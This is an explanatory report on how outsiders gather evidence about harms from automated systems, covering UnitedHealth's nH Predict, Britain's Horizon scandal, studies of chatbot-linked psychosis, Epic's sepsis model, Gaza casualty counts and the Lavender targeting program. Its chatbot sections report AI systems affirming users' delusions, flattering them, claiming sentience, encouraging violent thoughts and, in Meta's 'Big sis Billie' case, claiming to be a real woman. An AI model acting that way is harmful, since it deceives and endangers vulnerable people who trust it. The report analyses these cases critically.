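UnitedHealth maintains that the program decides nothing. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum calls the tool a guide for informing families and caregivers about the help a patient may need. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* summarises a report by the health-news site STAT, according to which internal documents show that managers set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the length the program projected. These accounts could both be literally true, because staff who have to meet that goal can make the program's projection decisive even if the program never issues a refusal. Patients could not have witnessed the goal, so even careful interviews with them would not have revealed it.

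The court may eventually get the evidence that patients lack. In March 2026 the judge granted, in whole or in part, six of the seven categories of documents that the patients had requested, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the patients until 14 September to submit expert declarations for class certification, when a judge decides whether a few named plaintiffs can sue on behalf of everyone affected. In August the two sides still disputed which defences UnitedHealth could raise. The patients' lawyers argued in *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that the company had waited too long to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a regulator has on file. The case was then almost three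 years old, and no court had ruled on whether nH Predict changed anyone's coverage.

### The subpostmasters and Horizon

A British case involving ordinary software shows what can happen when courts believe an operator over the people affected. Subpostmasters are the self-employed people who run most of Britain's local post offices. From 1999, the Post Office made them keep their accounts on Horizon, a system built by Fujitsu. Between then and 2015, courts reportedly convicted more than 900 of them of theft, fraud or false accounting based on Horizon's figures. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) compares this with 90 convictions in the previous eleven years, most of them after Horizon was first used in 1996.

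The subpostmasters told much the same story. Horizon showed that the branch should have held more cash than it did, and they couldn't find out why. The Post Office told many of them that nobody else had this problem. Most of them had never met, so their accounts were more independent than posts on X usually are.

Still, a thief would also have blamed the computer, so a subpostmaster's bare denial was weak evidence, and a hundred such denials were only slightly better. The circumstances around the denials were stronger evidence. Convictions ran at about seven times their earlier yearly rate, so either Horizon had exposed a great deal of hidden theft or it was reporting shortfalls that didn't exist. Some subpostmasters had also behaved in ways that make little sense for a thief. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, telephoned the Post Office's helpline 91 times about his shortfalls.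 The High Court nevertheless found against him in 2007, and he went bankrupt after it ordered him to pay £321,000 in costs.

The subpostmasters' own records helped bring 555 claimants together in a lawsuit, *Bates v Post Office*, but the proof came from Fujitsu's internal records of faults, which the Post Office had to disclose in the case. Experts for both sides agreed, based on those records, that bugs had caused lasting errors in branch accounts. In December 2019 the High Court held that the early version of Horizon had been far from robust and that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely. Parliament quashed the convictions by statute in May 2024. The subpostmasters' testimony had shown where to look, but it took about twenty years to obtain the proof.

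Affected people had to find out more for themselves about an older program called Capture. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who has campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords on 10 March 2026 that the Post Office had no information about Capture when he first raised the matter (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). He said that campaigners and individuals who came forward pieced together how the program worked, including its dependence on floppy disks that could become corrupted. The government has since agreed to pay compensation, but the Post Office was opposing the first Capture appeal.

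### The presumption that computers work

English law gave the Post Office an advantage over people like Castleton. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes a common-law presumption that a computer worked properly unless someone produces evidence that it did not. Until 1999, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed the section just as Horizon was arriving in post offices. The old test had weaknesses. An expert witness commenting on the Post Office Scandal website's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* recalls a case in which a store detective vouched for the computer.

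People disagree about how much the presumption contributed to the convictions. The academic project Probable Futures holds that it led to miscarriages of justice, while the journalist who runs Post Office Scandal knows of no subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted it. But a presumption can matter even when nobody mentions it, because it determines who has to produce evidence. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that the evidence needed to rebut the presumption is unlikely to be available without access to the system, and the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled that access. Their witnesses also assured courts that Horizon was sound, and some judges would probably have believed them even without the presumption. Early disclosure of Fujitsu's fault records would have helped the subpostmasters more than a change in the burden of proof alone.

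In the March debate Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed to abolish the presumption. Under her clause a court could admit computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable. The usual objection is that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent, so changing the burden of proof could impede prosecutors. In a speech reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, the crossbench peer Baroness Kidron quotes the government making this argument in 2024 and replies that evidence used so widely can hardly be "above the law". Parallel Parliament also records that Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative, answered the objection by citing a letter from the minister herself, which described stricter requirements in France, Germany and India. He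 observed that criminal justice in those countries had not ground to a halt.

The practical objection has less force against Chakrabarti's clause than against a test for every case, because the clause would have let most routine records through unchallenged. She still withdrew it, because the minister preferred to act through court rules. On 1 May the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the peers. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record concern about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer was working correctly. The draft is meant to promote compliance with two sections of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, one on business documents and the other on computer output that depends on information a person supplied. Arbuthnot had already complained that acting through the rules would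 leave the presumption in place. The committee signed its next set of amendments at a meeting on 12 June, and the *12 June 2026 minutes* contain no item on computer evidence.

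## Medical and epidemiological evidence

Outsiders investigating an illness start from a better position than the subpostmasters, who had to wait for Fujitsu's fault records. When somebody becomes psychotic after days of talking to a chatbot, a hospital records the diagnosis, the date and often the patient's own account, and the company behind the chatbot can't edit any of it. Doctors and drug regulators have long used such records to work out whether a product harms people. Their methods begin with a report on one patient, followed by series of similar cases, comparisons of how often people report a harm, studies of whole patient populations and finally outside validation, in which researchers check a system's output against what later happened. Each method helps to rule out an explanation that the previous one left open.

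### One patient

Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, describe Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and ADHD but no history of psychosis. After a 36-hour sleep deficit while on call, she began using OpenAI's GPT-4o, partly to find out whether her dead brother, a software engineer, had left behind an AI version of himself. The chatbot told her that it could never replace him, but it also listed traces of his life online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". Towards the end of another sleepless night, it told her that she wasn't crazy. Several hours later she was admitted to a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with her brother. She recovered within a week but relapsed three months later.

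The World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which manages its database of suspected drug reactions, sort these reports into six categories: certain, probable, possible, unlikely, conditional (more data needed) and unassessable. The assessor asks whether the timing fits, whether something else could explain the illness, whether the patient improved after stopping the drug, and whether the illness came back when she resumed it. A case is "probable" if other causes are unlikely and the patient improved after stopping the drug, and "possible" if the timing fits but another illness or drug could also be responsible.

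Ms. A's recovery in hospital and relapse after going back to ChatGPT are evidence that the chatbot contributed, but her sleep and stimulant use also changed both times. The hospital gave her antipsychotic drugs and withheld methylphenidate, the stimulant she took for ADHD. Before the relapse she had stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and slept badly while travelling. Lack of sleep and stimulants can each contribute to psychosis, so the case is "possible" by these criteria. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist who was not involved, took a similar view in Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, calling the chatbot unlikely to be the sole cause.

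The chat logs make this report much more useful than most. They show the chatbot encouraging the belief as it grew, and Pierre and colleagues conclude that it helped the delusions form, though they also report contrary evidence. By the time of the relapse, ChatGPT was running GPT-5, which Ms. A found "much harder to manipulate", and her delusions returned largely without its encouragement. So she could become psychotic without an agreeable chatbot, at least after a first episode.

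In 1965 the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill, who had helped to show that smoking causes lung cancer, listed nine things to consider before calling an association causal. He had populations in mind, and a single patient can speak to only some of them:

| Consideration | Question | Ms. A |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How much more common is the illness among exposed people? | One case can't show this |
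| Consistency | Do other researchers find the same elsewhere? | Other doctors have described similar patients |
| Specificity | Is the link confined to one exposure and one illness? | No, psychosis has many causes |
| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | Probably, though she may have had the idea about her brother before she asked |
| Gradient | Does more exposure bring more illness? | She fell ill after a whole night of chatting, which also cost her sleep |
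| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism? | Yes, the chatbot affirmed her belief |
| Coherence | Does it fit what is known about the illness? | Yes, but delusions took up new technology long before chatbots |
| Experiment | Does removing the exposure help? | She recovered, but her drugs changed too |
| Analogy | Do similar exposures do similar harm? | People can take on the delusions of someone close to them |

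Hill warned that none of his nine viewpoints on causation is conclusive by itself, so adding up the favorable rows would be a mistake. The row for strength of association, which is the most important, is empty.

Outsiders can add to the evidence on plausibility without studying patients, because anyone can talk to a public chatbot. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* reports that Elaine Shen and colleagues sent psychotic prompts to several versions of ChatGPT, and that every version gave some replies that were inappropriate or only partly appropriate. Transluce, a research organisation that tests AI systems, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants. In August 2026 it reported that newer models respond much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggle with fiction and roleplay about suicide. These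 tests establish that a chatbot can produce a dangerous reply, but they can't show how the reply affects a person. Transluce's result also suggests that what happened to Ms. A with GPT-4o might not happen with a chatbot released in 2026.

### Nineteen users

A case series describes several similar patients, so one person's unusual history is less likely to explain all the findings. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) adds the case of a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. Drugs were involved in his case, as in Ms. A's.

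*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed series so far. The researchers obtained the chat histories of 19 people, 391,562 messages in all, from users or relatives who reported psychological harm. Many came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who feel that AI has harmed them. The researchers wrote 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do in a message and used a language model to apply them. On a sample of 560 messages, the model agreed with the researchers almost as well as the researchers agreed with each other (0.57 against 0.61, where 1 is perfect).

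The chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2 percent of its messages, and more than 80 percent contained signs of sycophancy, meaning flattery or excessive agreement. When users disclosed violent thoughts, it encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases. One user believed that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees had to die, and later died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

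Like the transcripts that users post on X, these logs are good evidence of what a chatbot can do in real use but almost useless for estimating how often it does so. Everyone in the series had reported harm, and Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, so the series can't show how many heavy users stay well. They also had no logs from contented users for comparison, so if chatbots flatter everyone in 80 percent of their messages, flattery doesn't distinguish these 19 histories from any others. The same problem affects their finding that conversations ran longer after a user or chatbot expressed romantic interest. The researchers leave open whether the romance kept people talking or people already inclined to talk for hours were more likely to start one.

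Case series built from news stories are weaker still. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of press coverage, includes at least three suicides or suicide attempts to which relatives or clinicians believed a chatbot had contributed. The review cautions that descriptions of dependence on the chatbots come from journalists and families, not from any validated measure. Journalists also have little reason to write about a death in which the chat history was harmless.

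### Comparing reports

Drug regulators receive far more reports than they can investigate, so they look for combinations of product and harm that turn up more often than expected. The usual measure is the reporting odds ratio. Suppose a regulator collected complaints about consumer software and received these:

| | Reports of delusions | Reports of other harms |
|---|---|---|
| One chatbot | 20 | 80 |
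| All other products | 100 | 1,800 |

Most reports of delusions concern other products because most reports of any kind do. For the chatbot, the odds that a report mentions delusions are 20 to 80, or 0.25. For all other products, they are 100 to 1,800, or about 0.056. Dividing the first by the second gives a reporting odds ratio of 4.5, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2.6 to 7.6, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

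The comparison also rules out popularity as the explanation for the chatbot's many reports of delusions. Having more users should raise both numbers in the chatbot's row without changing the ratio.

Publicity about this harm raises only the first number in the row. If a newspaper reports that the chatbot causes delusions and 20 more people file reports as a result, that number rises from 20 to 40 and the ratio doubles from 4.5 to 9, although the chatbot's behavior has not changed. A general campaign urging people to report any problem with the chatbot would not distort the ratio. If it doubled both numbers, to 40 and 160, the ratio would stay at 4.5.

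One remedy is to use only reports filed before the first prominent story. This is difficult for delusions linked to chatbots, because the press covered them before doctors wrote about them. Pierre and colleagues cite news articles from spring and summer 2025, when psychiatric journals had published almost nothing on the subject.

The ratio can also fall for reasons unrelated to delusions. If 320 novelists complained that the chatbot had copied their books, the second cell would rise to 400 and the ratio would drop to 0.9. The ratio would then no longer suggest a problem with delusions, even though no patient had improved. A reporting odds ratio is useful for deciding what to investigate, but it can't measure risk without a denominator.

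### Searching hospital records

Hospital records provide a denominator, because hospitals know how many patients they treated. Researchers in Denmark searched psychiatric records from September 2022 to June 2025, covering nearly 54,000 patients, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings of each. They found 181 notes on 126 patients and judged that 38 of the patients had possibly been harmed. Delusions were the largest category, with 11 patients, and six cases involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Another 32 patients seemed to have used chatbots constructively, such as for company or to understand their symptoms.

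Nobody had systematically asked these patients about chatbots, so the 38 are only those whose doctors or nurses happened to mention chatbots in their notes. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the group, attributes part of the increase in such notes to greater awareness among staff, which is another example of the publicity problem. He also thinks that many more cases went unrecorded, which is probably right, but there is no way to tell from the records how many.

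The researchers stress that they have not shown a causal link, but OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, states that chatbot use "has directly led" to worsening illness and suicides. The entry also treats the whole study as one event, so anyone counting entries in the monitor would see one incident where the Danish team counted 38 patients.

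Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, did a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They began with 215,712 patients who had received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. Keywords and then manual reading narrowed these to 73 people who had a psychotic disorder and a relevant mention of AI in their notes. The raters sorted them into three groups:

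- 28 whose chatbot use had apparently made their psychosis worse, which the researchers call AI psychosis;
- 28 who had delusions about AI but no documented use of a chatbot;
- 17 who had used AI for something unrelated, such as finding recipes.

The second group is a valuable addition because a patient who believes an AI is controlling her may never have used one, and a keyword search alone would count her as someone harmed by a chatbot.

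Of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 patients who had used AI for something unrelated. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of psychosis may be especially vulnerable, but differences in what clinicians record could alone explain the gap. Clinicians who meet a patient for the first time try to find out what set off the episode, while unrelated AI use, such as asking for recipes, is more likely to appear in the long file of a patient they have treated for years. Twenty-five of the 28 patients had previously taken psychiatric medication. The raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

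They also found that 24 of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. About 57 percent of the study period fell after that release, so 16 cases would be expected then if cases were spread evenly over time. The excess suggests that GPT-4o may have contributed, but chatbot use also grew over the same period, and more clinicians knew to ask about it.

The Vanderbilt work is a cohort study, but it lacks the comparison that would provide the strongest evidence about cause. That would require following people who use chatbots heavily and people who don't, and counting how many in each group become psychotic. The study would also have to account for any differences between the groups that existed beforehand. Suppose that, regardless of chatbot use, 1 percent of people with a history of serious mental illness become psychotic in a year, compared with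 0.1 percent of everyone else. If 3,000 of 10,000 heavy users and 1,000 of 10,000 light users have such a history, there would be 37 cases among the heavy users and 19 among the light users. Heavy use would seem to nearly double the risk even though it had no effect. Comparing people with the same history would remove this source of error.

Even researchers who make a careful comparison could mistake heavy chatbot use for a cause of illness when it is an early symptom. People who are becoming manic sleep less and talk more, and they may turn to a chatbot at night when other people are asleep. To tell cause from symptom, researchers need to know when the heavy use began, preferably from dated logs. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that the existing evidence can suggest mechanisms but can't establish that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse. That is correct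 about the frequency of harm and its cause in a population, but a little too strict about individual cases. If a chat log shows a chatbot talking a patient out of following medical advice, and nothing else about the patient changed that week, a doctor could reasonably conclude that the chatbot probably contributed to the harm.

Researchers are planning better studies. South London and Maudsley, a British mental health trust, has a project to measure how often its patients' records mention chatbots and to examine whether chatbot use appears linked to psychotic symptoms. UCSF (2026) announced a joint study with Stanford that will compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records. Both are dated, so the comparison should help establish the order of events.

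### What the company can count

OpenAI has a denominator that no hospital can match. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for users active in a given week:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

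(The figure for suicide messages is broader than the one for users, because it includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.)

OpenAI reported about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to roughly 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning. By September 2026, more than a billion people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). Multiplying the old percentages by the new total could give a wrong estimate, because the models have changed and OpenAI warned that its later measurements might not be comparable.

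OpenAI also points out that detecting something so rare means tolerating false alarms. Suppose 500 of a million users are psychotic or manic. A detector that catches 400 of them and wrongly flags 3 in every 10,000 of the others will flag about 700 people, or 0.07 percent. About 300 of those flagged are neither psychotic nor manic. OpenAI did not publish its detector's error rates, so outsiders can't correct the figure.

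The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's crisis, because people who are already ill use it too. The World Health Organization estimates that there are about 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 1,400 out of 800 million people would die by suicide in an ordinary week even if the chatbot affected nobody. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma et al., 2019) puts the rate of new cases at 26.6 per 100,000 people a year, which would mean about 4,000 a week in a population of the same size. Journalists could therefore find a distressing case every day whether chatbots were harmful, harmless or helpful on balance.

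Bergson and colleagues write that their rate, 28 patients out of 215,712 or 0.013 percent, "converges with" OpenAI's figures, but it doesn't, because the figures measure different things. Their Vanderbilt figure is the share of mental health patients over more than three years in whom a clinician noted harm. OpenAI's 0.07 percent is the share of all users who show possible signs in one week, whatever the cause, and its 0.01 percent is a share of messages. The Danish figure, 38 out of 54,000, also comes to 0.07 percent, but that match isn't evidence of agreement either.

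To find out whether ChatGPT raises the risk of psychosis, a researcher would want to compare how often heavy and light users of the same age and medical history become ill. The researcher would also want to check whether admissions changed in the weeks after OpenAI replaced one model with another, since millions of people get the new model on a date unrelated to their mental health. Both comparisons need usage records for people who stayed well. Hospitals don't have these records, and support groups have no reason to collect them. OpenAI has them but lacks the diagnoses. Somebody would have to link the two, perhaps a research institute that both sides trust with the data and that returns only totals. Linking usage records to death registers could answer the same question about suicide.

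Outsiders can survey a broad sample of people without the company's help. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7 percent reported that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Unlike a support group, a survey includes people who came to no harm. But it relies on memory and on each teenager's idea of encouragement, which might or might not include a dark roleplay. Asking a random subset of those who said yes to share the conversation would show how often the conversations support the reports.

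### Checking predictions against outcomes

Hospitals that use software to predict illness often keep usage records and patient outcomes in the same database, so a researcher there can measure how well the software works without seeing its code.

The best-known example concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs fast treatment. Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, sold a model that scored hospital patients for their risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals used it, but Epic had published little about how it worked or how well it performed. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital. In this report's terms, the hospital was the operator and Epic the supplier, so the researchers were outsiders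 only to Epic, and a patient could not have run the same test.

They took 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and worked out from the records which patients had developed sepsis and when, using standard clinical criteria rather than Epic's own definition. There were 2,552 cases. Then they looked at the scores the model had produced before each patient became septic, ignoring any that came later. At the alert threshold the hospital used, the results were poor:

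- The model flagged 18 percent of all stays, 6,971 in total.
- Only 843 of those flagged, or 12 percent, developed sepsis.
- It missed the other 1,709 cases, two thirds of the total.

The Michigan researchers also calculated how often the model gave a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring would give 50 percent. Epic's own documents reported 76 to 83 percent, but the researchers found 63 percent.

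Epic objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before relying on the model. Tuning could have moved the threshold to reduce false alarms but miss more cases, or the reverse. It would not have improved the 63 percent figure, which doesn't depend on any threshold.

Part of the gap came from the definition of success. Epic had trained the model on billing codes for sepsis, and one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. Such a model can score well because its predictions partly reflect what doctors already suspect. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested this idea on more than 77,000 Michigan hospital stays. When they included all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, the model again ranked patients correctly about 62 percent of the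 time. Its performance fell to about chance when they included only predictions made before doctors had begun to act.

In October 2022 STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, gave less weight to doctors' orders and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. The 2021 figures therefore come from a version that Epic has since replaced and shouldn't be used to judge the new one. A US rule that took effect in January 2025 required suppliers of certified health-record software to tell hospitals how they had developed and tested such models.

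An outsider could use the same design on many systems. The patients suing UnitedHealth, for example, could compare nH Predict's estimates with how long similar patients needed care when nobody cut their coverage short. If an insurer stops paying on the predicted day and the patient then goes home, the prediction looks accurate because it caused the outcome. In hospitals, by contrast, an alert that leads a doctor to prevent sepsis will look like a false alarm. Predictions are easiest to test when the system ran silently and nobody acted on them.

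### Estimating cases that nobody recorded

When some cases appear in no record at all, two incomplete lists can still give an idea of the total. Suppose psychiatrists in one country list 200 people with delusions involving chatbots, a support group lists 150, and 30 people are on both lists. The support group found 30 of the psychiatrists' 200 patients, or 15 percent. If it found the same share of all cases, then its 150 members are 15 percent of the total, which must be 1,000:

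total = 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000.

The two lists contain 320 different people, so about 680 would be on neither. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch and see how many marked fish turn up in the next.

The calculation is valid only if being on one list does not change a person's chance of being on the other. If psychiatrists send their patients to the support group, the overlap might be 60 instead of 30, and the estimate would fall to 500 when the true number is still 1,000. If people who join online groups tend to avoid hospitals, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high.

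Researchers also have to match names across lists, which is a serious obstacle in studying chatbots. The Human Line Project rightly removed identifying details from its logs before giving them to Moore and colleagues, who therefore could not check the logs against a hospital's list. War researchers have had better data, because lists of the dead often include names, ages and identity numbers.

### Wounds and deaths in Gaza

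Jamaluddine and colleagues (2025), in *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip from Oct 7, 2023, to June 30, 2024*, used three lists: the Gaza health ministry's hospital records, an online form on which families reported deaths, and obituaries on social media. A third list lets researchers estimate how much the other two depend on each other. They estimated 64,260 deaths from injuries, with a range of 55,298 to 78,525, while the ministry had counted 37,877. A family killed together, with nobody left to fill in a form or post an obituary, could be missing from all three lists.

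In *Violent and Nonviolent Death Tolls for the Gaza War*, Spagat and colleagues (2025) checked the toll by a different method. Their interviewers asked 2,000 households who had died, and the researchers estimated about 75,200 violent deaths by early January 2025. The two studies cover different periods, but both put the toll well above the ministry's count. The studies' methods have different weaknesses, so they are largely independent sources.

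Wounds can help to identify the weapons that caused them. Bullets, metal fragments, blast waves and heat injure the body in recognisably different ways, and surgeons sometimes remove fragments that a weapons expert can identify. For *Patterns of war related trauma in Gaza during armed conflict* (2025), El-Taji and colleagues surveyed 78 international doctors and nurses who had worked in Gaza. Drawing on logbooks and shift records, these clinicians reported 6,960 weapon injuries, two thirds from explosives and the rest from firearms. The figures describe people who reached a hospital alive, so they underrepresent weapons that kill on the spot and attacks in places that ambulances couldn't reach.

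Medical and epidemiological evidence cannot show whether software chose a target. A bomb that destroys an apartment block causes the same blast injuries whether an analyst picked the building after a month of surveillance or accepted the suggestion of a program such as Lavender, which reportedly ranked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The injuries therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1 for the claim that an AI system took part, and ten thousand more patients with the same injuries would not change that ratio.

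Patterns across many strikes are slightly more informative. If deaths in people's homes rose sharply in the week an army began using a targeting program, that would be consistent with the program having had an effect. But the army may have loosened its limits on civilian deaths, chosen different bombs or started a ground offensive at the same time, and any of these could change who dies and where. Separating these causes would require a record, for each strike, of what the program recommended and what the officers then did, which hospitals and morgues don't have.

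## Leaked documents and insider accounts

Officers who approve an army's strikes know what the software recommended and what they did next. Employees of an insurer or a chatbot company have similar knowledge of their own systems. Some of these insiders talk to reporters or hand over files, and outsiders often have no other way to learn how staff used a system from day to day.

### Documents and witnesses

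A leaked document shows what somebody wrote, which may differ from what people did. Suppose a former manager at the insurer that cut off the woman with the broken hip gives a reporter a memo telling reviewers to follow the program's predictions. If the memo is genuine, it proves that someone gave the instruction, but not that reviewers obeyed it, since employees often ignore memos. A reviewer could say what she did, but her memory may be wrong and she saw only her own cases. A leaked log would be better evidence than the memo or the reviewer's account, because a computer recorded the events as they happened, but logs are hard to leak because they are large and closely guarded.

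### Authenticating a leak

Before using the memo, the reporter has to find out whether it is genuine. She would normally make these checks:

1. Access and motive. She confirms from a contract or payslip that the manager worked there, and asks how he got the memo. If it went only to the legal department, he has some explaining to do. An angry source can be truthful, but his motive suggests what he might exaggerate or leave out.
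2. Provenance and metadata. She asks for the original file, which may contain its author's name, its creation date and earlier versions. A forger can edit all of these, so metadata that match the memo are only weak support. A creation date two years after the date on the memo would be a bad sign, though copying a file can also change its date.
3. Fit with known facts. She checks whether the sender held that job on that day. The most useful details are ones that were not public when she received the memo, because a forger working from press reports would not have known them.
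4. A second source with separate access. Another employee who received the memo directly would be valuable. One who got it from the manager would add nothing.
5. The operator's response. She describes the memo to the insurer and asks for comment. A company has almost no reason to vouch for a damaging fake, so a confirmation is close to conclusive. A bare denial is worth little, because companies deny true stories as well as false ones. A denial with details that she can check is worth more.

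### Meta's chatbot rules

In August 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz described an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, with rules on what chatbot behavior staff and contractors should treat as acceptable. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. It called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with its policies.

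The confirmation established that Meta's written rules had allowed such conversations. The word "erroneous" is harder to accept because, according to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, although they may not have read every example in the 200 pages. The leak did not show how often chatbots flirted with children. A spokesman admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent, but Meta declined to provide the revised rules.

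Outsiders can learn more from leaked rules and a transcript together than from either alone. *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, the Pulitzer Prizes' reprint of the agency's stories, describes the case of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man whose mind had declined after a stroke. A Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie" assured him that it was a real woman and gave him an address. In March 2025 he set out to meet her, fell on the way and died of his injuries. The transcript, which his family gave to Reuters, shows what the chatbot wrote. The leaked rules did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet, so the chatbot did not break them.

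### What six officers said about Lavender

The best-known insider account of a military AI system has been much harder to confirm or refute. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, reported on an Israeli program of that name for +972 Magazine and Local Call. His sources were six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and worked directly with AI that generated targets. They said that Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Anyone with a high enough rating became a potential target, they said, and the air force usually struck targets at home, at night.

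The most quoted statements come from different numbers of witnesses and belong to different levels of claim:

| Statement | Who made it | Level of claim | The army's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender combined data on people in Gaza and helped to identify militants | All six officers | An AI system took part | Largely agrees, but calls it a database |
| It marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants | Four officers | How often (people marked, not people killed) | Denies that a kill list existed |
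| An officer spent about 20 seconds on each person | One officer, "B.", about his own work | The output changed the result | An analyst must examine every target independently |
| About 10 percent of those marked were not militants | B. and other officers, from an internal check | How often | Gives no error rate |
| The army knew this and approved the lists anyway | B. and other officers | What the operator knew | Says its tools reduce errors |

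The 37,000 figure was a peak. B. said the number depended on the rating the army required before treating someone as an operative, and that officers attacked at a lower threshold on days when they ran short of targets.

The 10 percent figure comes from a check about two weeks into the war, when intelligence staff reviewed a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found that it had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90 percent of cases. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking the reasons for each choice. A random sample is what an outsider would ask for, and with 300 people chance would shift the result by only about 3 points either way. But outsiders know the result only from the officers' accounts, and it applies to the threshold in force at the time. When the army defined an operative more broadly, Lavender marked more police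 and civil defence workers, so the error rate probably rose. B. said most of the mistakes occurred when a militant had given his phone to a relative, and the check may have missed such cases.

The 20-second figure describes how one man worked. He used the time to check that the target was male, and said that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Later that month, +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* attributed the 20 seconds to "intelligence officers", in the plural, but cited no new witness to support the change.

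The officers also disagreed about dates. One of them, "E.", said that the army bombed junior militants on a large scale for only a week or two at the start of the war. The others said that Lavender's lists were approved about two weeks in, and one said that it took a few more weeks to enter everyone Lavender had marked into the programs that tracked people to their homes. If E. is right, that bombing was nearly over when the army began to rely on Lavender, and Lavender had much less effect than the rest of the article implies. The disagreement also suggests that the officers had not rehearsed a common story.

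Abraham also had a lecture from before the dispute. In 2023 the head of an AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, spoke at Tel Aviv University about a machine that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said his team ranked the results and set a threshold. He had no reason to embarrass the army, so the lecture is good evidence that the army had a machine of the kind the officers described. The lecture doesn't support their account of how officers used Lavender in the war, because he insisted that people made the final decisions.

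### Where the two sides disagree

In its fullest reply, dated June 2024 and last revised in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence, and denies that it is a list of people cleared for attack. Under IDF rules, an analyst must examine each target independently, an authorised officer must approve it and a commander then decides whether to strike.

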